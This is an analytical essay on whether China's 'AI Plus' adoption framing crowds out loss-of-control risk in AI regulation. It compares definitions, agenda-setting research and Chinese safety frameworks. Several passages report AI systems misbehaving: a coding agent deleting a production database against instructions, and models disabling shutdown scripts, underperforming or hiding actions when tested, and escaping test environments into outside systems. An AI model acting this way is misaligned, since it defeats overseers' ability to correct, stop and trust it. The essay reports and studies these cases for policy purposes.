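# Does treating AI as an industrial technology crowd out loss-of-control risk in regulation?

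## What do "AI Plus", "general-purpose", "frontier" and "AGI" mean, and what is loss of control?

Governments disagree about what kind of thing artificial intelligence (AI) is, and the terms they choose appear in their laws. China's "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council set out in August 2025, treats AI as a capability to add to every sector of the economy and society. The European Union has laws for "general-purpose" models. California regulates the developers of "frontier" models, and some lawmakers prefer the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

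People might build AI systems that they can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down. This risk is usually called loss of control, and it is a concern whichever of the four terms is used. A government busy spreading AI through factories and hospitals may well overlook this risk, but ordinary industrial rules might also cover an uncontrolled general system even if they weren't written with one in mind. Judging between these possibilities requires clear definitions, because a single model can fit several of the labels at once and "loss of control" has at least two meanings.

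### Four words and one factory

"AI Plus" means adding AI to a particular field, such as manufacturing or medicine. Zhou (2025), in *AI ascent calls for people to fasten seat belts*, a comment piece in China Daily, described the policy as embedding AI in production and daily life. The headline suggests that people who describe AI this way may still worry about it. This outlook can be called the diffusion framing, which treats AI mainly as something to spread and measures success by adoption.

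"General-purpose" AI models and systems can perform a variety of tasks, whereas narrow AI does one thing or a few similar things. These definitions come from the fullest glossary, in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, including China. Even a chess program that beats every living player is narrow. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, counts as general-purpose under the report's definition because researchers can adapt it to many problems.

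A "frontier" model is one near the limit of what AI can do. The British government used the word in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which it addressed to "frontier AI organisations" before that year's summit at Bletchley Park. The frontier moves, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because somebody has trained a better one. Legislators often use a training-compute threshold instead, which is a fixed amount of computation used in training above which duties begin.

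Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines "AGI" as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Other definitions differ on which tasks count and which people the system is compared with, so a lawmaker who adopts the term will also face those disagreements.

Suppose a company trains a large general model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a scheduling tool, which assigns jobs to machines and shifts to workers, and a car-parts factory buys the tool. An official who thinks in terms of AI Plus will focus on the tool and hold the factory, and perhaps the software firm, responsible for it. To this official, the model is an input, rather like electricity. An official who starts from "general-purpose" will focus on the model and hold its developer responsible, even for uses the factory never had in mind.

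Under the term "frontier", the same developer is responsible, but only while its model remains among the most capable. If the software firm switches to an older model to save money, the tool may work exactly as before but no longer contain a frontier model. Under the term "AGI", someone must first decide whether the model has reached human level. A scheduling tool would not qualify by being good at scheduling, and the responsible party is whoever builds, or sets out to build, the general system beneath it.

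The labels overlap in practice. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, which conveys the idea of "frontier" without using the word. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) groups frontier models, general-purpose AI and "foundation models" together and largely doesn't distinguish between them.

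### What a rule attaches to, and whom it binds

The factory example reflects a distinction between two kinds of rule. A use-based rule applies because of what someone does with an AI system, such as hiring staff or treating patients, while a model-based rule applies because of what a model is or can do, regardless of its use. The difference is largest before a product exists. While the developer is still running the model on its own computers (called internal deployment), no factory or hospital is using it, so a rule about factories or hospitals does not apply.

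Rules also differ in how binding they are. Authorities can enforce binding law against the people and firms it addresses. Soft law consists of guidance, strategies and voluntary codes, which may shape behaviour but are not enforceable in themselves. Technical standards are documents in which specialist bodies set out how to do something. They are usually voluntary too, but a law can give them legal weight. In the EU, for example, a firm that follows an officially cited "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the law.

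The EU mixes these levels in regulating general-purpose models. The AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of such models. Independent experts then drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission (2025), in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes as a voluntary tool. A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it meets its legal duties, while one that doesn't sign must show this another way. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The best-known regulatory definition of loss of control is in that safety chapter, so it is part of a voluntary text that helps companies show they comply with a binding one.

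### What counts as losing control

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories must consider for their most advanced models. The other three are harmful manipulation, large-scale cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues, in their chapter on the subject, define it differently, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

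These two definitions differ in what they cover. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research (2025), applies both to a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. The European wording arguably covers the event, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it falls well outside the international report's definition because people regained control easily.

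The Playbook's comparison used the report's 2025 edition, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noticed that this left it unclear whether the definition covered a system that people could recapture, but only at enormous expense. The 2026 chapter explicitly includes cases where regaining control is extremely costly. The summary and glossary still use the older phrase, so a lawmaker who copies the glossary will get a different threshold from one who copies the chapter. The difference matters for emergency planning, since there is little to plan for once recovery is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

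Published definitions diverge in other ways. Some concern control and others oversight, and it is possible to have one without the other. A supervisor who can watch a machine but not stop it has oversight without control, while an unattended machine with a working off switch can be controlled but is not being overseen. Authors also disagree about how capable the system must be. Some have superintelligence in mind, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The 2025 version of the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, referred to advanced systems "such as AGI". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) omits those words from its definition. That seems an improvement, because tying the definition to AGI makes it easier to argue that the problem can wait until AGI arrives.

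The 2026 Consensus also covers two kinds of loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine the measures people use to restrain them. In passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer exercise meaningful control. Bengio and colleagues recognise both but confine their chapter on loss of control to the active kind. Only the passive kind could result from a programme of rapid adoption alone, with every system working as intended.

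### Misalignment, autonomy and takeover

"Autonomy" and "misalignment" are often used to mean loss of control, but neither is the same thing as loss of control. The European code usefully distinguishes the two by listing autonomy among a model's capabilities and misalignment among its propensities.

A system can act autonomously without anyone losing control of it. For example, the factory's scheduler acts autonomously if it reassigns jobs overnight without human approval, but the manager still has control if they can overrule it in the morning.

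Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to pursue aims or follow rules that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong goal, so it was misaligned, but it was hardly out of control. Loss of control can also occur without misalignment. Someone might deliberately instruct a system to evade its overseers, or the system might malfunction at a bad moment. Stix and colleagues therefore argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger.

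Takeover is the extreme outcome, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people. Some experts take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously, while others find them implausible. Bengio and colleagues think severe, active loss of control would require three conditions at once: the system can undermine control, it has a propensity to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. A factory using AI can influence only the third condition. A misaligned model used for scheduling would have fewer opportunities without internet access than with a company credit card and permission to rent servers.

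The likelihood of loss of control is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, though it still supports continued monitoring as models become more autonomous. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published two months earlier, treated highly autonomous, goal-directed general systems as an imminent concern. Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of loss of control. A reviewer who counts only systems that nobody can bring back under control will find less evidence than one who counts every agent that has switched off a monitor in a laboratory.

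### Degrees of severity

One response to the muddle is to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the standard example.

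They developed this scheme by reading 130 works on the future of AI. Forty scenarios in those works fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, but only 12 of those were concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. They plotted the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They drew the line between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to identify national-level events.

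The labels are useful, but the measurement behind them is weak. The paper uses the same estimate of economic loss for both severity and persistence, so its graph really has only one dimension. An AI agent that survives on rented servers for a year and resists every attempt to remove it, but does little damage, would be highly persistent and not at all severe. The method has no place for such an agent, even though a regulator would want to hear about it early. The smallest loss among the 12 scenarios is around $30 billion. None of the scenarios is a Deviation, so the category that includes today's incidents has no example with an estimated loss. The paper describes its boundaries as inexact and invites better methods.

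*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, sets out one rival scale. Level 5 on that scale means a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms, with corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale. It still leaves "limited containment options", so it begins well short of extinction.

### The smaller sense, and the word 失控

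Engineers use "loss of control" in a more modest sense. It can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, or that a car has left the path its driver intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives the general principle behind one established school of safety engineering. Designers set limits within which a system must operate, called safety constraints, and a controller keeps the system within them. Control is lost whenever the system operates outside those constraints.

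By that standard, a robot arm that swings past its safety fence is a case of loss of control, even if a worker stops it within seconds. This is operational loss of control, in which a particular machine or software agent leaves its set limits during a particular task. It requires no general intelligence and no resistance to being switched off. Factory regulators have good reason to write rules about it, since it can injure people nearby, but those rules may do nothing about a general model that copies itself to another company's servers.

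Chinese has one word, 失控 (*shikong*), for both. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. It gives the word's general meaning two dimensions: something, which may be a person or a machine, fails to operate according to set rules or human wishes, or people can no longer handle and manage something, such as an AI system. The robot arm fits the first. The second comes closer to what Bengio and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't require the loss to be lasting or the system to be general. A Chinese policy text can therefore use 失控 to mean only a malfunction like the robot arm's. Another common word, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out.

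Sometimes the context makes the meaning clear. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and must ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reproduces his remarks. He was plainly not talking about industrial robots, though his speech was not legally binding.

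English also uses "loss of control" in both senses. In November 2026 California sued the developer OpenAI over what *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) calls 80 "loss-of-control incidents", including a July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents may be grave, but they are recoverable, since the state could count 80 of them and then sue. In either language, the safest way to tell which sense a text means is to look at what it requires people to be able to do. A duty to stop a machine when it leaves its work area concerns the smaller sense, and a duty to find and shut down every running copy of a model concerns the larger one.

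## How could a vocabulary crowd out a risk?

Crowding out means that a government's description of AI as something to spread through industry causes the risk of losing control of general systems to get less attention or weaker law than it otherwise would. A statute that never mentions the risk doesn't establish this, since the same government might have ignored the risk even if it had talked about frontier models. Testing the claim requires working out how vocabulary could have this effect, what evidence each mechanism would leave, and what else could produce the same evidence.

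### Crowded agendas

Political scientists have long treated attention as scarce. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) argued that setting the public agenda is a zero-sum game, in which one issue gains attention only when another loses it. A television newscast has room for 12 to 15 stories. Survey respondents who can name as many important issues as they like average no more than four or five. Policymakers have the same limits, and they also have to agree on priorities as a group. Zhu thought budgets were the best measure of those collective priorities.

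Zhu tested the theory on three issues that worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. He compared weekly counts of news stories with polls about the country's most important problem. News about the deficit drew concern away from the war, and news about the war drew concern away from the deficit. Contrary to the theory, stories about the war or the deficit increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships he tested as supporting the theory, but two of those four were not statistically significant. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, later found displacement in online media after South Korea's Sewol ferry disaster of 2014.

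So zero-sum competition is a reasonable first guess for unrelated issues, but a poorer one for issues that people connect. Industrial adoption and loss of control of AI are fairly closely connected. For example, a minister who promises AI in every factory may prompt someone to ask what happens when it goes wrong.

The related "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology holds that people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Researchers used the COVID-19 pandemic to test this. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) found that attention to climate change and terrorism fell as the pandemic took hold, but worry about them did not. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues) found little sign of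 weakening concern about the climate among 1,858 British residents surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020. If officials respond the same way, they could stop working on loss of control while remaining just as worried about it, and asking for their opinions would not reveal the change.

Zhu describes competition between issues, while Baumgartner and Jones (1991) describe competition between images of a single issue. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book on American politics, they argue that every policy has rival images but that public attention tends to settle on one at a time. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they thought it dangerous. While the positive image lasted, the industry and friendly officials built what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*,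 explains that such a monopoly combines a dominant idea of what the problem is with an institution that keeps out people with other ideas.

Nuclear power is the best precedent here for crowding out, because enthusiasm for an industrial technology shaped the institutions that governed it. It also suggests that crowding out can end, because those institutions' monopoly collapsed once nuclear power's public image changed.

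### Four routes from words to law

The simplest way is by taking up officials' attention. When a government announces a national programme to spread AI, ministers hold meetings about it and their staff draft plans and budgets for it, which leaves fewer hours for a risk that has no programme. If this happens, work on loss of control should fall after the launch, with fewer hearings, fewer staff and perhaps a bill that drops off the legislative calendar. The amount of work has to fall, not just its share, because the share would also fall if officials published ten times as many pages about AI in factories and the same number about loss of control.

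If work on control held steady or grew after a launch, that would count against this mechanism. There is also reason to expect a weaker effect inside a bureaucracy than at the top, where a president can attend to only a few things at once. Cairney describes how governments divide policy into small specialist areas and deal with them simultaneously, which political scientists call parallel processing.

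Legal definitions could crowd out the risk even if everyone were paying attention to it. A drafter who thinks of AI as something firms apply will naturally define it in law as a product, a service or a use, and put the duties on whoever supplies or operates it. This would probably produce a use-based rule, which would miss a general model that copied itself out of its developer's data centre during testing.

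If definitions matter, that gap should appear in laws drafted with adoption in mind but not in laws drafted with models in mind. Adoption-minded laws that cover the escaped model would count against the mechanism, as would "frontier" laws that don't. Definitions could do lasting damage because they stay in force after ministers change their minds.

If policymakers describe AI as a matter of hospitals, factories and banks, it makes sense for the ministries of health, industry and finance to regulate it, and each will write rules for the uses in its own sector. The health ministry may regulate a diagnostic tool very well, and the industry ministry a robot arm, without either having the power to investigate how the model behind both behaves when someone tries to shut it down. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, notes that the framing of an issue can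 alter who has formal authority over it. In Cairney's account, officials and firms who agree on the problem have an interest in presenting it as dull and technical so that outsiders leave them alone, which suggests why such an arrangement might last.

If assigning AI to ministries in this way crowds out the risk, we would expect to find sector rules on operational loss of control, such as a robot arm leaving its work area, but no authority that can demand information about a general model itself. Evidence against this would include a body with powers over models working alongside an adoption programme, or sector ministries that regularly pass warnings about models to someone who can act on them.

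Adoption targets could themselves draw officials' attention away from loss-of-control risk. Suppose a provincial official must report each year what share of local firms use AI, and superiors base promotions on that figure. A safety test that delays a rollout by three months lowers the figure, which doesn't account for any disaster the test prevented. Senninger and Seeberg's *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* lists four kinds of information that may draw politicians to a problem: statistical indicators, public concern, rival parties' attention and news stories. Officials get statistics on adoption every year, but they may have none on severe loss of control until it is too late to use them.

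If performance indicators crowd out attention to the risk, officials with adoption targets are likely to enforce the same safety rules more loosely than officials without them. Someone who read only the laws would miss this. Equal enforcement would be evidence against this explanation, as would a scorecard that penalizes safety failures as heavily as slow adoption.

### Experiments on how people hear about AI

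The nearest experimental test concerns the reverse worry. Critics often complain that talk of "existential" risk from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparable, distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

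Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content rather than tone. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

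The existential headlines did what one would expect to beliefs about existential risk. They raised the perceived capability of AI to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. (A ten-point version of the question in June gave 0.31, which was not significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.) If the same headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. This is what happened to them:

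| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

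Only the drop in perceived impact in May looks like distraction. Its p-value is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the larger June study didn't reproduce the drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction. That seems right, though their title makes a slightly stronger claim.

Some of this probably carries over to legislators, who needn't discount one side of AI because they have just read about another. But a survey respondent can rate every risk nine out of ten, while a legislature that spends its session on one bill may not get to the next. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, likewise treats them as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle questions about funding or regulatory attention. The experiments don't test the effects of legal definitions, ministries or adoption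 targets.

The experiments also tested whether a weaker concern could displace a stronger one, since participants already thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In crowding out, a benefit that people can see would displace concern about a remote risk. That concern may be easier to displace. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a message test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme. Hoes and Gilardi's group that read about benefits is the closest match to the diffusion framing. They plot that group's ratings but discuss effect sizes only for the existential headlines. Their data are public, so someone else could calculate the effect for the benefits group.

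Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested the effect of praising AI, but for its environmental benefits rather than its safety. The 2,142 Americans in their sample read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental costs, or no text. Reading about benefits raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by about 15 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 4 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. If safety works the same way, praise for AI increases support for subsidising its adoption without turning many people against regulation. Part of the difference may be because the texts and the subsidy were both about energy use in buildings and the regulation was not.

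The one experiment on legislators themselves is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), in which they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails emphasised technological competition and others ethical implications. The offices were equally likely to respond to either, by clicking on links or by signing up for or attending a webinar. In their later account, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), they conclude that different frames are "still in play". This is only weak evidence against crowding out, because clicking on a link takes much less commitment than voting for a bill. Each office also received only one kind of message, so none had to choose between them. And one of the ethical stories was about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition,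 which is not a case of loss of control.

Schiff's text analysis found a similar pattern in Congress. Of 1,477 tweets about AI by its members from 2017 to 2019, 413 used the ethical frame and 417 the innovation frame, so enthusiasm for innovation had not crowded out ethics. But Congress responded with more attention only after the public discussed AI's economic side, not its ethical side. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda, found that ethics had entered policy only partially, as an addition to a traditional innovation strategy.

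Surveys of citizens may overstate how much legislators care about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals. People favoured proposals aimed at safety over those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points. The preference was weakest in China and India, and in China it was not statistically significant. It was also weaker among people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, and lawmakers tend to resemble that group more than they do the average voter.

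### Other explanations

Countries that talk about AI differently also differ in other ways, so it is easy to overestimate the effect of the talk. Lowy Institute's *The real AI gap between China and the West* argues that Western talk of risk slows adoption, which is the opposite of the concern about crowding out. But it also contrasts China's central data agency with Australia's scattered regulators, and scattered regulation might slow adoption regardless of how people talk about risk.

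A government may talk about adoption because it already doubts the risk. Officials who see AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, have more reason to talk about its use in factories than to write rules about AI escaping human control. Their doubt would then explain both the vocabulary and any lack of rules. Timing can help separate this explanation from crowding out, which would be more believable if a government's legal work on the risk shrank after its vocabulary changed, while its view of the danger stayed the same.

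Competition or lobbying might cause both the vocabulary and the weak law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that lenient rules may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. In Washington, companies have promoted the idea of a race with China. After Donald Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If such pressure is the cause, changing the vocabulary would do little to strengthen the law. It is also unclear how much the vocabulary determines policy, since legislators use the race to justify very different positions, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

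Countries without frontier developers have little to regulate at the model level. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and public statements, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union. They rated the emphasis on development high in all 14 strategies. Attention to safety ranged from low in six, including Egypt's and Senegal's, to high in Nigeria's and Morocco's. The development framing can't explain that variation on its own, because all 14 strategies shared it.

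The strategies were much more alike on frontier AI, which received little attention in almost all of them. Crowding out would explain that, but so would the fact that these countries mostly use frontier systems that others build. Iluobe and Selvan also discuss scarce resources and the influence of large technology firms. It would be better to look for crowding out in a country such as China, which has both an adoption programme and its own frontier developers.

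Law may also follow incidents. Cairney notes that attention to an issue can jump after a "triggering event". On this view, governments everywhere will do little to regulate loss of control until something frightening happens, and will then write rules whatever vocabulary they use. It would be stronger evidence of crowding out if two governments suffered similar incidents and the adoption-minded one responded with a rule for a single sector while the other wrote a rule for models.

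Several of these explanations could be true at once. A government might choose the diffusion framing because it doubts the risk, later take the risk seriously, and then find that its definitions and its ministries' remits don't cover it. The framing would then have its own effect on regulation, even though it began as a result of the government's doubt.

### Mention, legal force and a working trigger

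A single score for how seriously a country takes loss of control would mix up different failures, so the country chapters cover three things separately.

A text counts as mentioning loss of control only if it names loss of control in the larger sense. A rule about a stray robot arm does not count, even if the Chinese text uses the word 失控 ("loss of control") for it.

Legal force means that the text puts an enforceable duty on someone, which Zhang Jun's speech to the Security Council did not.

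A duty has a working trigger if it would begin in a real case, early enough to be useful. A duty to report accidents with products on the market may be binding, but a model that escapes during internal testing would not trigger it. A law can also have a working trigger without mentioning the risk. A law requiring everyone who runs an automated system to be able to stop it might well apply to an escaped model, provided the developer still counted as running it.

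Limited attention should mainly leave loss-of-control risk unmentioned and laws unfinished, while narrow definitions and divided ministries should lead to duties that aren't triggered when they are needed. The effect of adoption targets is harder to detect this way because they could weaken a duty that looks sound on paper. Legal force should therefore be judged by evidence of enforcement as well as by a duty's wording.

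## Did loss of control disappear from Chinese policy after "AI Plus"?

China has both an adoption programme and its own frontier developers, and it is the hardest case for the claim that treating AI as an industrial technology crowds out loss-of-control risk. The State Council left that risk out of AI Plus in August 2025, but Chinese officials had described it a year earlier. They returned to it about three weeks after AI Plus came out and wrote about it in stronger terms in 2026.

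### The 2024 scenario

The earliest of these texts is the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, which TC260 released on 9 September 2024 to carry out the Chinese government's diplomatic Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has more power over AI and online services than any other Chinese regulator.

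In one of the framework's scenarios, TC260 could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as China's first explicit scenario of this kind. Such behavior goes beyond equipment failure, so the scenario is plainly about loss of control in the larger sense.

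The scenario would have been hard to turn into rules because there is no agreed test for self-awareness, whereas a regulator can check whether a model has copied itself to another server. The framework also wasn't binding. Still, it rules out one innocent explanation for why AI Plus doesn't mention the risk, that nobody in the Chinese government had yet described it.

### What AI Plus includes and omits

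The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus Opinions, is addressed to every provincial government and national ministry. It sets out six areas for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Its instructions range from crop breeding and elder care to public tendering and research methods in philosophy.

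The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

These numbers are less exact than they look. In his September 2025 essay *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan reports asking several people, including some Chinese people with legal or policy backgrounds, whether the percentages apply to the six areas or to the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most added that the text wasn't clear. He thinks such targets are "more gestural than actual".

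It is hard to punish an official for missing a number that nobody can calculate, which weakens the idea that adoption targets distract officials from safety but doesn't refute it. Sheehan describes plans like this as "call-and-response", in which the leadership signals a priority and local officials compete to act on it in the hope of better performance marks and faster promotion. After an earlier AI plan in 2017, one district police bureau bought person-tracking software and one development zone set up a venture capital fund. Officials can earn credit this way without a precise target, but they would get none from AI Plus for finding out whether a model resists being switched off.

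AI Plus covers risk mostly in item 14, on security. The State Council names three dangers there: hallucinations, algorithmic bias, and "black-box" models, whose workings people can't inspect. Elsewhere it asks officials to assess the risk to employment, study AI's effects on human judgement and ethics, and manage the risks of state investment in AI. It also refers to "AI application risks" in the part on global cooperation, without listing any.

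"AI Plus" doesn't mention AI that deceives its developers, copies itself, seeks power or refuses to shut down. But it doesn't mention terrorists using AI to make biological weapons either, so it leaves out catastrophic risks in general. It does cover newer worries, such as unemployment caused by AI, which Sheehan had not previously seen a higher-level Chinese document address directly.

The State Council's two calls for AI to be "controllable" don't count as mentions of loss of control, because the word is too broad. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, also called for "autonomous and controllable" AI hardware and software, in a speech about self-reliance in technology. A chip can be controllable in that sense even if nobody can control the model running on it.

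Item 7 calls for better ways to assess what models can do, but only to improve their abilities. This is a missed opportunity, because a test showing that a model can break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test it, would be just as useful for safety.

The omission is probably explained by who wrote AI Plus. According to Sheehan, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, wrote it and the State Council released it. The NDRC also coordinates the programme. Its planners focused on the economy and may have assumed that the CAC would deal with dangerous models. Dividing the work this way could begin to crowd out loss-of-control risk, but it does no harm if the CAC does its share.

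Some officials and researchers have since tried to fit safety into the programme. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from a research institute under the industry ministry, describes AI Plus as a "flywheel" in which innovation leads to applications, which lead to more innovation. It recommends putting a "safety core" inside the flywheel so that industry can keep growing. This is a sensible approach to a medical chatbot that invents drug doses, but it is less helpful for a model that evades its developers' control, where the right response may be to halt this cycle of innovation and application.

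### Framework 2.0, about three weeks later

The State Council published AI Plus on 26 August 2025. In mid-September, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the safety framework, which gave loss of control more prominence than before. TC260 now described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to a later expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

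*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix on trustworthy AI that lists human control first. The appendix calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates.

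This version also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which could mislead anyone counting mentions of loss of control. In this third sense of the phrase, the danger is that terrorists might learn something from an AI system that may be working exactly as its developers intended.

Framework 2.0 is also weak evidence about the effect of AI Plus. It came out only three weeks after the State Council published the programme. Since it covers nearly thirty risks and had contributions from leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, most of the work must have been under way before AI Plus was published. At most, it shows that AI Plus didn't lead the CAC to remove loss of control from the framework. A better test is a document that officials wrote while AI Plus was in force.

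### Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is such a document. The committee released it on 14 September 2026, more than a year after AI Plus. The state news agency's announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and one of the CAC's technical centres among the bodies that worked on it under the CAC's guidance.

In 2024 TC260 wrote about what future AI might do. The clearest change in version 3.0 is that TC260 now writes, in the preface, that AI has already begun to accelerate its own development, through models that learn and optimise on their own and through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

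The section on model risks is more specific. To complete a task, TC260 warns, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may even deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse users' commands. A box then gives three kinds of reported case:

- Some models, when told to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
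- Some recognised that they were being tested, and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better evaluation.
- Some broke out of their test environment to improve their scores and intruded on a real outside system.

The last case closely resembles the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, though TC260 names neither company. All three cases are more useful to a regulator than the 2024 self-awareness scenario, because an inspector can tell a developer to rerun the shutdown test and show the result. TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can interrupt AI systems and whether safety evaluations work.

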